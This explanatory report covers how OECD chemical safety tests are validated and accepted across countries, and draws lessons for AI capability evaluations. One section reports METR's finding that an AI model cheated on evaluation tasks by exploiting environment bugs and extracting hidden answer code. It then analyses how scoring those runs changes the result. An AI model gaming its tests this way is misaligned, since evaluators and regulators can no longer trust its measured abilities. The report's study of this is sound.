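# Formal validation of chemical safety tests as a template for AI evaluations

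## How a toxicity test becomes evidence that regulators accept

Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, governments usually want data on how it affects people and the environment. Laboratories produce those data with test methods, which are defined procedures for measuring a chemical's properties or harmful effects and interpreting the results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes agreed versions called Test Guidelines. The OECD has worked on them since 1981 and says they include more than 160 harmonised methods, covering effects on human health and wildlife, the fate of chemicals in the environment, and pesticide residues.

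Test Guidelines carry legal weight because of a decision the OECD's governing Council made on 12 May 1981, summarised in OECD's *Legal Acts / Standards*. The decision, known as Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), requires member countries to accept each other's safety data if a laboratory produced them under a Test Guideline and under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a quality system for running and recording safety studies. A manufacturer can therefore test a chemical once and file the results in many countries, which saves money and laboratory animals. Governments now want to rely on tests of AI systems too, and the chemical system is an example of what that requires.

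### Hazard and risk

Most toxicity tests measure hazard, which is a substance's capacity to do harm. Risk is the chance that harm will occur, and it also depends on exposure. Concentrated lye destroys skin, so it is equally hazardous in a sealed drum or an open bucket, but the risk is much lower when the drum is sealed.

OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) describes hazard testing as the first step in chemical regulation. Someone must then estimate how much of the substance will reach people and decide what to allow, so even a faultless hazard test does not settle whether a product may be sold.

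### One skin test, from bench to file

Some tests of whether a chemical is corrosive, meaning that it damages skin irreversibly, use human skin cells grown into a thin sheet of tissue. Suppose a small Danish company develops such a test. It drips a chemical onto the sheet, waits an hour, and uses a dye to measure what share of the cells is still alive. The company hopes regulators will accept this test in place of one on rabbits.

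The company must first define the method. In its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), the OECD asks developers for the biological basis of the test, the effect it measures, the criteria for interpreting results, and the place of the test among other sources of information. Here the biological basis is that dead cells in the dish stand in for destroyed skin on a person. The criteria are a data interpretation procedure, a predetermined rule for turning raw measurements into a conclusion. For example, the company might classify a chemical as corrosive if fewer than 50% of the cells survive. It should set this cut-off before the main study, because a cut-off chosen afterwards could be picked to make the test look more accurate.

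The next step is validation, which establishes that a method is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. A method is reliable if it gives the same result within and between laboratories over time, and relevant if it measures or predicts the effect of interest and is useful for its purpose. The company starts with a smaller "prevalidation" study to fix problems in the protocol. Then it needs a ring trial, in which several laboratories run the same protocol on the same samples. The samples are coded so that the technicians don't know which ones are known to destroy skin and which are known to be harmless.

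Many promising methods stall at this point. The OECD puts the laboratory costs of validating one method at roughly €200,000 to €500,000, excluding staff, and validation can take a couple of years or more. Academic researchers have little reason to help, since repeating the same experiment many times is hard to publish and does not advance their careers. In January 2023, the officials who run the Test Guidelines Programme publicly asked governments for money to show that methods developed in one laboratory also work in others.

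If the company gets through the ring trial, scientists independent of the study review the data. The OECD can publish their review separately from the study. For EpiSensA, a test for chemicals that cause skin allergy, the OECD lists the validation study as report 384 in its testing series and the peer review as report 383.

From here the company depends on governments. Under the OECD's guide to developing Test Guidelines (OECD, 2009), companies and scientists must submit proposals through a National Co-ordinator, an official whom each government appoints. The European Commission and the OECD's own Secretariat can also propose projects. The Danish co-ordinator fills in a Standard Project Submission Form, which covers the regulatory need for the test, its scientific importance, any animal welfare benefits or cost savings, and the evidence on reliability and relevance.

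The co-ordinators decide together, as the Working Party of National Co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines Programme (WNT). According to OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*, they represent regulatory authorities and meet once a year, usually in April. They can put the skin test on their work plan, decline it, or include it conditionally and ask for more information, such as missing data on the method's performance. Drafting of the Test Guideline can't begin until someone has critically appraised the validation, including a comparison between laboratories where feasible.

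The Secretariat then sends the draft to countries, usually giving them 6 to 12 weeks to comment, and treats silence as agreement. Each country's co-ordinator combines the views of national experts into a position paper. Industry, environmental groups and animal-protection organisations can send their own. Slankster-Schmierer (2026), in *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*, describes how one coalition of animal-protection groups takes part as invited experts, co-leading some projects and attending the April meeting. The public can also comment. OECD's *Draft Test Guideline on Determination of the Solubility and Dissolution Rate* (2025), which deals with nanomaterials, was open for comment for six weeks in autumn 2025. That project began with a form the United States submitted in 2013.

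Suppose a German toxicologist objects that one hour is too short to catch slow-acting acids. The Secretariat can bring the experts together in two ways. It can hold a consultation, where experts attend in a personal capacity and debate the science. When agreement looks within reach, it can hold an expert meeting, where experts nominated by their countries also speak for their governments. OECD explains this second role by the policy consequences of MAD, because the final text will determine which data those governments have to accept.

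Once the co-ordinators agree, the draft goes through higher committees to the Council. In the 2009 procedure, these were a Joint Meeting on chemicals and then the Environment Policy Committee. The committees have since changed, and the OECD reported that after its April 2021 meeting the WNT sent a guideline on skin allergy to a Chemicals and Biotechnology Committee for final approval. According to the 2009 account, a new Test Guideline becomes part of the 1981 decision on MAD, an international legal act, on the day the Council adopts it. The OECD also publishes many guidance documents, which are advisory and fall outside MAD.

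A Korean manufacturer can now pay a laboratory in Spain to run the skin test on a new solvent under GLP, then file the report in Korea and Canada. Both regulators have to accept the data, but each decides how to act on it under its own country's chemical laws.

Full formal validation applies mainly to new tests. OECD acknowledged in 2005 that regulators accept many long-used methods without formal validation by present-day criteria, and that the Test Guidelines rest largely on such methods.

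### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The terms "validated", "GLP-compliant" and "accepted under MAD" mean different things, though people apply them to test results as if they were grades on a single scale.

Validation tests whether a method is sound in general, but it cannot show whether a laboratory swapped two samples in a particular study.

GLP addresses whether a study was done properly, through planning, records and archives that let an inspector reconstruct what happened. But a laboratory could follow GLP fully and still produce a well-documented result from a test that predicts nothing.

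MAD legally requires a country to accept another country's data when they come from a Test Guideline study conducted under GLP. MAD is a Council Decision, and OECD notes that such Decisions bind all members that do not abstain when the Council adopts them. If the Danish company's test has passed its ring trial and peer review but the Council has not adopted it, a regulator may accept or refuse the results. MAD also does not require countries to agree on what the data mean for a product, so Canada could restrict the solvent and Korea could allow it based on the same report.

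The answers do depend on each other. Governments would be unlikely to promise to accept foreign data without some assurance about both the method and the study. The co-ordinators who approve the method also represent the authorities that will later receive the data, so objections tend to come up while the text can still be changed.

### The validation bodies: ECVAM and ICCVAM

A company can get help organising its validation study from two specialised public bodies, one in the European Union and one in the United States. Both grew out of efforts to reduce animal testing. They cannot adopt Test Guidelines.

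The European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) began in October 1991 with a Communication from the European Commission. According to the laboratory-animal science federation FELASA, the Communication cited Directive 86/609/EEC, which required the Commission and member states to support the development, validation and acceptance of methods that could reduce, refine or replace animal use. The centre later became the EU Reference Laboratory for alternatives to animal testing (EURL ECVAM), which Norecopa's *European Union Reference Laboratory for Alternatives to Animal Testing (EURL ECVAM)* records as formally established in 2011. It is based in Ispra, Italy, and is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

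EURL ECVAM's current mandate comes from Directive 2010/63/EU. Annex VII makes the laboratory responsible for coordinating validation at Union level, keeping public databases on alternative methods, and promoting dialogue between regulators, industry, scientists and animal-welfare groups. The laboratory can therefore organise a validation study of the skin test, but the annex gives it no power to make a regulator use the result. It does have access to the OECD through the Commission, which can propose projects there and whose co-ordinator works at the laboratory.

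The American body is the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM). According to its own history, ICCVAM started as an ad hoc group of 15 federal agencies and became a standing committee in 1997. Congress made it permanent through the *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000*. Its members are the heads of agencies that use or regulate toxicity testing, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, or their designees.

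ICCVAM reviews test methods and sends recommendations to the agencies. Each agency whose programme requires or recommends toxicity testing then has 180 days to review a recommendation and reply in writing. The law tells it to adopt the recommendation unless it finds one of four things:

- the test is not biologically relevant enough for the agency's regulatory goal;
- the data would be less useful, in amount or scientific value, than those from the agency's current method;
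- the agency does not use or require testing for that class of chemical or that effect;
- the test would not satisfactorily meet the agency's needs and its mandate from Congress.

The fourth ground is broad, and Congress added that agencies may retain final authority over how they incorporate a recommended method. In practice, ICCVAM can make an agency respond in writing, which has some value, but cannot make it accept the method. The Act also lets developers bypass the committee and submit a method or data directly to an agency.

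A separate centre, NICEATM (named in the Act as the National Toxicology Program Interagency Center for the Evaluation of Alternative Toxicological Methods), does much of the scientific work for the committee. NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, announced a new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application (ORIVA) on 15 June 2026 to speed up the development and use of human-based research methods. NICEATM is now one of ORIVA's two divisions and, according to NIH's *About ORIVA*, leads on validation and scientific support for ICCVAM. The other division will steer research funding towards human-based methods. The reorganisation does not change the committee's legal powers, which come from the Act.

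ICCVAM also contributes to the OECD route. The US National Coordinators belong to the committee and collect American comments on draft guidelines, as NICEATM's *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities* explains. ICCVAM members are co-leading a revision of the OECD's 2005 guidance on validation, and NICEATM expects the revision to go forward for approval in the 2027 review cycle.

### What an AI evaluation is

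An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Suppose a government wants to know whether a language model could help someone break into computer networks. Evaluators build 40 practice networks, each with a security flaw and a hidden file. They run the model on each network ten times, and a small program checks whether the model retrieved the file. The model might succeed at least once on 12 of the 40 networks. Other evaluations use exam questions, or have people or a second model grade written answers. Some measure conduct more than skill, such as whether a model stays within the limits of its assigned task.

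A language model only takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces output, so it cannot attack anything until software passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The harness is that software, together with the tools, prompts and settings the model runs with. It might let the model take 50 steps or 5,000, keep notes or start afresh each time, and search the web or work offline. Any of these choices can change the same model's score.

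Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Evaluators may reword the instructions, supply better tools, allow more attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. Elicitation matters because a low score could mean either that the model cannot break into the other 28 networks or that the evaluators did not find the setup in which it can.

The distinction between hazard and risk carries over fairly well to AI evaluations. The score on the practice networks is closer to a hazard finding. Risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, and how well defended the real networks are.

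Once a law relies on results like these, the three questions arise again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. If a Californian developer files the score of 12 out of 40 with a regulator in Brussels, the regulator needs to know whether success on practice networks predicts success against real ones. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether an evaluation measures the ability it claims to. The regulator also needs to know whether the developer tested the right version of the model, recorded the harness in full and kept the failed runs. And if the developer files the same score in Tokyo, somebody has to decide whether the Japanese authorities must accept it or may insist on running the test again.

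## What it means to validate a test method

A developer can run a test on practice networks carefully and still not know whether success there predicts success against real ones. Toxicologists use validation to answer this kind of question about the test itself. The main international text on validation is the OECD's 2005 Guidance Document 34. The OECD wrote its principles for biology-based tests but says they may apply to other methods too.

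### Reliability, relevance and purpose

Under the OECD's definition, validation establishes that a test is both reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. A test can be reliable without being relevant. If laboratories used a pH meter to find chemicals that corrode skin, any two would get nearly the same reading, so the test would be very reliable. It would identify strong acids and alkalis, but it would miss many of the chemicals that corrode skin by soaking through the outer layer and poisoning the cells beneath.

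The words "for a specific purpose" matter as much as the other two parts of the definition. According to the glossary the OECD attached to the guidance, "A test method is never valid in an absolute sense". The glossary also distinguishes "validated" from "valid". A method is validated once its studies are complete, and valid if it proved good enough for the purpose. A validated method can therefore be unfit for use, although most people, including those who run validation studies, say "validated" when they mean that a method passed.

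Tests on human skin models show how narrow a purpose can be. Two commercial models, EPISKIN and EpiDerm, detected corrosion well enough for the EU to adopt a test based on such models in 2000. ECVAM, the EU's validation centre, also funded preliminary studies of both for skin irritation, which is milder, reversible damage and harder to detect. *ECVAM's activities in validating alternative tests for skin corrosion and irritation* reports that neither model met the criteria for a full validation study on irritation at that stage.

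Scores on the practice networks would need to be interpreted with the same care. If one model scores 12 out of 40 and another scores higher, that might be good evidence that the first is worse at hacking, but poor evidence that it is harmless.

### The eight principles

In 1996 an OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on eight principles for validating a test. The OECD reworded them slightly in 2005. Each guards against a way a test can mislead people.

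1. The developer should state the scientific basis of the test, its regulatory purpose and why anyone needs it. Otherwise people may stretch the results to questions the test was never meant to answer.
2. The developer should describe how the thing measured relates to the effect of interest. The link can be a statistical correlation, but the OECD prefers a biological one, since a correlation found in 60 chemicals may break down on the sixty-first.
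3. A detailed protocol should be available, including how to analyse the data and decide on a result. Without it, two laboratories could run different tests under one name, or an analyst could choose a flattering cut-off after seeing the data.
4. Studies should show how much results vary within and between laboratories. A test that works only in the hands of its inventor is no use to a regulator.
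5. Laboratories should try the test on reference chemicals, substances whose effects are already known, that resemble those it will be used on. They should test enough of them under code. This guards against easy samples, and against technicians who see what they expect to see.
6. Someone should compare the results with existing toxicity data and with information from the species of concern, which is often humans. Several laboratories can agree with each other and all be wrong.
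7. Ideally, the supporting data should come from work done under GLP, and developers should point out any that do not. This guards against errors that nobody can trace afterwards.
8. All the supporting data should be open to expert review, so that a developer cannot show only the runs that went well.

The same principles apply to old and new methods, but the amount of evidence needed depends on the test. A duckweed test measures whether a chemical slows the growth of a plant that regulators want to protect. Its relevance therefore needs little proof, and validation mostly has to show that different laboratories get the same result. The skin models need much more evidence because a sheet of cells in a dish is only a stand-in for a person.

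The sixth principle is hard to satisfy when a test measures an effect that nobody has measured well before. The OECD accepts that a rigorous check of accuracy may then be impossible. It asks instead for an assessment of the test's relevance based on the available information, preferably with periodic reviews as more comes in. Many AI evaluations would start in this position, because there are few confirmed cases of the harms they are meant to predict.

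### What the result will be used for

How good a test has to be depends on what people will do with the result. The OECD describes several roles.

A screening test is quick and simple, and helps regulators decide which chemicals to look at first. One example tests whether a chemical binds to the oestrogen receptor in a dish. Some screening tests can identify active chemicals, but a negative result from them is very little evidence that a chemical is inactive.

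A definitive test produces enough data to characterise a hazard without necessarily requiring another test. One example is a study that follows laboratory animals through two generations to look for reproductive harm, although assessors still read its results alongside other data.

Adjunct tests help assessors interpret the results of other tests. For example, if a chemical causes tumours in rats, a study of how different species absorb and break it down can help assessors judge what the rat result means for people.

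A replacement test takes over from an existing screening or definitive test. It should offer some advantage, such as lower cost or using fewer animals, and the OECD wants validation to show unambiguously that the new test performs at least as well as the old one.

An AI developer could ask every new version of a model 200 quick questions about hacking, and test it on the full set of practice networks only when the score jumps. The questions would then be a screening test, and a false alarm would waste a few days of work. If the developer skipped the networks and cited a low score as proof of safety, it would be using the questions as a definitive test, and would need far stronger evidence about how often they miss a dangerous model.

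### New experiments and old data

Validation can be prospective or retrospective. In a prospective study, scientists run new experiments because the existing evidence has gaps. Before they begin, they should have a clear purpose, a standardised protocol and criteria for interpreting the results.

A retrospective assessment relies on data that already exist. ICCVAM, the US committee on alternative methods, assessed a mouse test for chemicals that cause skin allergies this way in 1998. Scientists from three companies submitted existing results for 209 chemicals, 126 of which also had guinea-pig results for comparison. A panel of 13 independent experts asked for original data and further statistical analyses, then unanimously recommended the test, subject to some changes in procedure.

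This saves money and animals, but reviewers have to work with whatever was recorded. Laboratories may have used different versions of the protocol, so it may not be valid to pool their results. Journals often lack space for full data, and some reports were never published. The OECD therefore asks reviewers to obtain the protocols and analyse the raw data themselves.

Most real cases need some of both, and ECVAM proposed a "modular approach" for combining them. It sorts the evidence into seven modules:

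- the definition of the test, including its purpose and scientific basis;
- repeatability and reproducibility within one laboratory;
- transferability, meaning whether another competent laboratory can learn to run the test;
- reproducibility between laboratories;
- predictive capacity, or accuracy;
- the applicability domain, which is the range of substances and effects for which the test works;
- performance standards, which set out what a similar new test must match.

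The modules can be completed in any order. A company's own test records might already cover reproducibility within one laboratory, and a published comparison with rabbit data might cover accuracy. The company would then pay for new experiments only on the modules that still lack data. When ECVAM eventually ran a full validation study of EPISKIN and EpiDerm for skin irritation, it used these modules to assess the results (ECVAM, 2006).

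### A worked case: the skin corrosion study

ECVAM's 1996–97 study of skin corrosion tests shows what validation involves. The standard test at the time was to put a chemical on a rabbit's skin and look for damage after three minutes, one hour or four hours.

ECVAM began with a smaller study of three alternatives, using 50 coded chemicals. One of them, a human skin model called Skin², identified 96% of the corrosive chemicals in one laboratory and 64% in another. The OECD includes the case in its guidance and says the difference pointed to a need for a better-defined protocol and more training. Reviewers recommended a full study once the methods had been refined, and ECVAM added EPISKIN as a fourth test.

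A separate committee then spent almost a year choosing and obtaining 60 new chemicals. It required at least one original report of a rabbit study for each, and it avoided filling the list with extreme acids and alkalis because a pH meter could have identified those. An outside organisation coded the samples and sent them to the laboratories. The laboratories did not know what the codes stood for, and they had to submit their results to ECVAM before anyone broke the codes.

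Three laboratories ran the EPISKIN test, and each tested every chemical three times on three different batches of tissue, which makes 60 × 3 × 3 = 540 runs. The protocol appears in a US review of the study, NICEATM's *Episkin™, EpiDerm™, and Rat Skin Transcutaneous Electrical Resistance (TER)* (2001). A technician put a small amount of the chemical on three pieces of tissue, one for three minutes, one for an hour and one for four hours. After rinsing the tissue, the technician added a yellow dye that living cells turn blue, and measured the strength of the colour the next day. Tissue treated with harmless salt water provided the baseline:

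Viability (%) = 100 × colour from the treated tissue ÷ average colour from the salt-water tissue

The data interpretation procedure for EU classification was as follows:

- if viability is below 35% after three minutes, the chemical "causes severe burns";
- if viability is at least 35% after three minutes but below 35% after four hours, the chemical "causes burns";
- if viability is still at least 35% after four hours, the chemical is not corrosive.

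Such a rule needs careful wording. The summary in the same US review describes the cut-off as a 35% decrease in viability, but the protocol requires viability to fall below 35%. A chemical that left 60% of the cells alive would be classed as corrosive under the summary's wording but not under the protocol.

The results for all 540 runs, with both grades of corrosive chemical combined, were:

| | Corrosive in rabbits | Not corrosive in rabbits | Total |
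|---|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN result: corrosive | 201 | 60 | 261 |
| EPISKIN result: not corrosive | 42 | 237 | 279 |
| Total | 243 | 297 | 540 |

Sensitivity and specificity summarise a table like this. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the test identifies as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it identifies as negative. Both measures treat the rabbit results as the correct answers.

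Sensitivity = 201 ÷ (201 + 42) = 83%

Specificity = 237 ÷ (237 + 60) = 80%

The chance that a particular result is right depends on those two figures and on how common corrosive chemicals are among those tested. In the study, where nearly half of the runs were on corrosive chemicals, 201 of the 261 positive runs were correct, or 77%. If a company tested 1,000 chemicals and 50 were corrosive, it would get about 41 correct positives and 192 false ones, so only about 18% of the positives would be correct.

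The 540 runs also amount to a sample of only 60 chemicals, because testing one chemical nine times reveals little about how the test will do on the next. (The OECD's account describes 30 corrosive and 30 non-corrosive chemicals, but NICEATM lists 27 and 33, which fits the number of runs.) Going by the majority of runs for each chemical, the test classified 50 of the 60 correctly. It missed four corrosive chemicals, three of them amines, and gave false alarms on six others, including a 5% solution of potassium hydroxide. Rabbits tolerated that solution, but a 10% solution burned them.

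ECVAM had set its criteria for success in advance, allowing for the variability of the rabbit data. EPISKIN and a test on rat skin met them, but Skin² did not. The version of Skin² in the study, which exposed the tissue for only ten seconds, raised no false alarms but detected just 43% of the corrosive chemicals. The US Department of Transportation had accepted this test in 1994 based on the manufacturer's own data, so the result is a good reason for having tests checked independently.

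The study fell short of the eight principles in places. According to NICEATM, Fentem and colleagues, who published the results in 1998, did not explain why the cut-off was 35%. They also did not publish the measurements for each chemical by run and laboratory, so the American reviewers could not recalculate how reproducible the test was. The OECD describes the study as fully GLP-compliant, whereas the US review says only that laboratories worked in the "spirit" of GLP. Both say there was no formal audit.

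Two committees agreed on how well EPISKIN performed but disagreed on which uses that performance was good enough for. In March 1998 ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed it as a replacement for the rabbit test. The American committee, ICCVAM, reviewed the same results and drafted a more cautious recommendation in 2001. Under that draft, regulators could act on a positive result without further testing, but a negative result should be followed by an animal test, starting with a single animal. That caution seems reasonable, since 42 of the 243 runs on corrosive chemicals came out negative.

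### When the scoring rule is in doubt

A follow-up study shows how much a test's accuracy depends on the data interpretation procedure. EPISKIN had gone off the market, so ECVAM supported a trial of EpiDerm on 24 of the same chemicals. One rule classified a chemical as corrosive if viability fell to 50% or less after a three-minute exposure, which gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 100%. A second rule added a one-hour exposure with a lower cut-off of 15% viability, which raised sensitivity to 88% but reduced specificity to 86%. The OECD considered the first rule useful for screening but not good enough for a replacement test, and the second excellent.

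The gap between rules can be much wider in AI evaluation. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

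METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, this model would need them under two of the three rules.

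METR had a rule before it began, so it did not pick a number afterwards. But none of the rules clearly measures what the model can do, because cheating on a 20-hour task does not show whether the model could have done the work honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it could not, and counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as the same skill as writing the software. Discarding such runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

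The skin test has a similar weakness. Some chemicals, if not fully rinsed off, can turn the yellow dye blue by themselves, which makes dead tissue look alive. Laboratories can run extra controls to measure how much of the colour comes from the chemical and correct for it. METR can look for cheating, but it has no equivalent way to work out what result an honest attempt would have produced.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is expert judgement, and another evaluator with the same three figures (11.3, 71 and 270) could have reached a different one. To validate the standard rule, someone would have to show that it gives the right answer for models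 whose ability without cheating is known from other evidence. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would make the choice of rule matter less.

### Whether long use can replace validation

Most of the tests behind the Test Guidelines have not been through anything like the skin corrosion study. The OECD acknowledges that regulators accepted them based on their history of use instead. New tests are also judged against some older ones, so any errors in the older tests carry over into the new tests' accuracy figures.

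There is some reason to accept long-used tests without formal validation. A test that hundreds of laboratories have run for decades has a long record, and its users know many of its quirks. Validating an old animal test from scratch would also use more animals. The guidance treats history of use as one of the factors that determine how much new evidence a method needs. But it does not exempt old methods from the principles, and a method with a long history and published data should satisfy them even without a full prospective study.

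Long use is weak evidence that a test works, because a test can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. If a laboratory clears a chemical and some users later get a rash, they are unlikely to trace it back to the test. When ICCVAM's panel reviewed the mouse test, toxicologists had been using guinea pigs to test for skin allergies for more than 65 years. In the data submitted to the panel, the guinea-pig and mouse tests each matched human results only 72% of the time.

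The Draize rabbit test for skin irritation, which John Draize and two colleagues described in 1944, has a poor record of reproducibility. Retrospective analyses have found that it gives the same result less than 50% of the time for mild and moderate responses, according to *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (2024). The same substance could be classed as a moderate irritant in one study and a non-irritant in the next. This is less of a problem for corrosion, where the damage is severe.

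Sometimes users do notice a problem, but confirming and fixing it can still take experiments. In 1984 the OECD adopted a guideline for testing whether chemicals harm the reproduction of water fleas, and through use people came to recognise that the results could vary. In a 1985 European ring trial of a revised version, results varied unacceptably between laboratories. Researchers then investigated the fleas' genetics, food and water to find the causes, and the OECD adopted an improved guideline in 1998.

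Long use therefore does not validate a test, though it can supply much of the data needed for validation. Long use of the Draize test produced enough repeated studies to compare, and comparing them revealed the test's poor reproducibility.

A record of past use is less useful for AI evaluations than for chemical tests. Sulphuric acid behaves the same way today as it did in 1984, so old results with it are still evidence of how well a test works. AI models change, and a test that worked on earlier models can fail on a new one. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness, so it could not use its experience with earlier models to decide which of the three figures to believe.

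## Whether different laboratories get the same result

METR itself produced all three of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they do not show what another organisation would have found with the same tasks. Validation of a toxicity test has to show whether different laboratories get the same result, because under MAD regulators must accept data from laboratories they have never visited. If two laboratories could classify the same chemical differently, a company could choose the one whose result it preferred.

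### From one laboratory to several

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Suppose the Danish company tests a solvent on its sheet of skin cells and 62% of the cells survive. If the company runs the test twice more that afternoon and gets 60% and 63%, the test looks repeatable. A harder check is to repeat it over several weeks, with new batches of tissue and different technicians.

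The company must then show transferability by teaching the test to other laboratories. Reproducibility between laboratories is how closely those laboratories' results agree when they test the same samples.

A test that works in one laboratory can fail in others. A 2024 commentary on ring trials, *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, gives the example of a cell test for chemicals that act like oestrogen. The first version gave encouraging results in the lead laboratory but failed when other laboratories tried it. Researchers then built a more stable cell line with a better signal. The new version of the test worked in other laboratories, and the OECD adopted it.

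### How a ring trial runs

A ring trial starts with training. The Danish company sends its protocol to, say, laboratories in Spain and Korea, shows their technicians how to run the test, and has them practise on chemicals they can identify. Technicians in Madrid might take "rinse the tissue" to mean one gentle rinse, while those in Seoul do five hard ones. Such differences need to be found during training, because nobody can adjust the protocol once the coded part of the trial begins.

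As in the skin corrosion study, someone outside the laboratories then chooses and codes the chemicals and sends every laboratory a portion of each.

Each laboratory usually tests every sample several times. Acceptance criteria determine whether a run counts. For example, every run might include a positive control, a chemical known to destroy skin cells. If the cells survive, something has gone wrong, and the laboratory must discard and repeat the run. The protocol has to set these criteria in advance, for the same reason that it has to set the cut-off in advance.

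The organisers also set targets for the trial as a whole. For tests that sort chemicals into two groups, the targets have often been that each laboratory reproduces its own classifications at least 85% of the time and that different laboratories agree at least 80% of the time.

Finally, a statistician who works for neither the developer nor the laboratories analyses the data. The analysis involves choices, such as how to treat a laboratory whose results look odd, and a developer would be tempted to choose whatever helps the test pass.

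### How far apart two results can be

Disagreement between laboratories has two sources. Results vary when one laboratory repeats the test, and some laboratories also get consistently higher or lower results than others. Statisticians measure each kind of spread as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and add the two:

Reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

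Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points within a laboratory and 6 points between laboratories. The reproducibility variance is 6² + 3² = 45, and its square root, the reproducibility standard deviation, is about 6.7 points.

Each laboratory's result has a variance of 45, so the difference between two laboratories' results has a variance of 2 × 45 = 90 and a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, single results from two laboratories would differ by no more than 1.96 standard deviations, or about 19 points, in 95% of comparisons. For two results from the same laboratory, the corresponding limit is about 8 points.

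With a test like this, a regulator who received results of 60% and 45% for the same solvent would have no reason to conclude that either laboratory had made a mistake. More runs at each laboratory wouldn't help much. If each reported the average of ten runs, the within-laboratory variance would fall from 9 to 0.9, but the two averages could still differ by up to about 17 points. A laboratory that calculates its margin of error only from its own repeat runs will miss most of the uncertainty.

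Estimating how much results vary between laboratories takes a fair number of laboratories. If the results from three laboratories have a standard deviation of 6 points, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 38 points.

The same spread matters more for chemicals whose true survival rate is close to the company's 50% cut-off. Two laboratories would almost always agree on a chemical with a true survival rate of 80%, but they would agree only about 53% of the time on one with a rate of 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A test could therefore pass a ring trial because the organisers happened to choose few chemicals near the cut-off.

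For this reason, *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* recommends comparing the measurements as well as the classifications. Measurements contain more information, so a trial may need fewer chemicals. The trial of a test on fish gill cells used six chemicals in five laboratories, while some skin and eye trials used up to 24 chemicals per laboratory. If regulators later move the cut-off, scientists can check the new cut-off against the old measurements without running another trial.

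### What goes wrong when a test moves

Some failures come from details that no one thought to put in the protocol. One test uses embryonic stem cells to detect chemicals that harm embryos, and the cells have to float freely in a dish. When several laboratories tried the test, the cells kept sticking to the plastic, even though the laboratories had all ordered the same product from the same supplier. According to the commentary, the supplier may have sterilised dishes for the American market differently. The inventors would probably not have discovered this by repeating the test in their own laboratory.

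Experience with a technique can also lead a laboratory to different results. In a trial of tests for cell poisoning, one laboratory already knew the technique, and its results differed substantially from those of the lead laboratory and a newcomer. The laboratories met to review the protocol and found that the experienced one had been adding a treatment to its culture plates, which helped the cells grow but made them less sensitive to the positive control.

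In a transatlantic trial of a skin irritation test, shipments of living tissue arrived at least a day late on several occasions. The laboratories used the tissue anyway because they had no instructions for late deliveries. Invalid runs and inconsistent results were linked to these delays.

The comet assay, which detects DNA damage in animals, took several rounds to fix. In one early round, two laboratories failed to detect damage from the positive control, and five laboratories disagreed about which substances were harmful. After revising the protocol, the organisers began full validation with four coded substances. The only new substance, which the body must convert before it does damage, still did not give reproducible results, so experts reviewed other data on it.

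The commentary lists several more cases:

| Test | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cell test for effects on the male hormone receptor | Results varied too much within a laboratory, because the cells also responded through another receptor | Researchers removed the other receptor, and the new version passed |
| MCF-7 cell test for oestrogen-like effects | Reproducibility between laboratories was 54% (14 of 26) | Work stopped after 2012 |
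| h-CLAT, a cell test for skin allergy | Reproducibility between laboratories fell below the target | Approved after further ring trials and changes to the protocol |
| U937 cell test for skin allergy | Problems arose on transfer | Stopped, restarted and approved with a new protocol |
| IL-18 test on NCTC cells for skin allergy | Reproducibility was poor in prevalidation | Stopped |

### Whether ring trials are worth the time

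Validation is slow, and some people have proposed skipping ring trials to speed it up. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* argues against this, partly because the trial is often not the slow step. The ring trial of KeratinoSens, a cell test for skin allergy, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015. The experiments on fish gill cells took less than two years, and the OECD adopted that test five years later. The delay often arises at the start, because developers try to transfer a test before it is ready.

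The list of failures is good evidence that tests can fail when they move to another laboratory. But it includes only troubled cases, so it doesn't show how often a ring trial finds nothing wrong. Several of the problems also appeared within one laboratory or during transfer, before any full blind trial, so they are better evidence for careful preparation than for the trial itself. The sticky dishes are a stronger argument for the trial, since a regulator in one country could have relied on a test that laboratories in another could not run.

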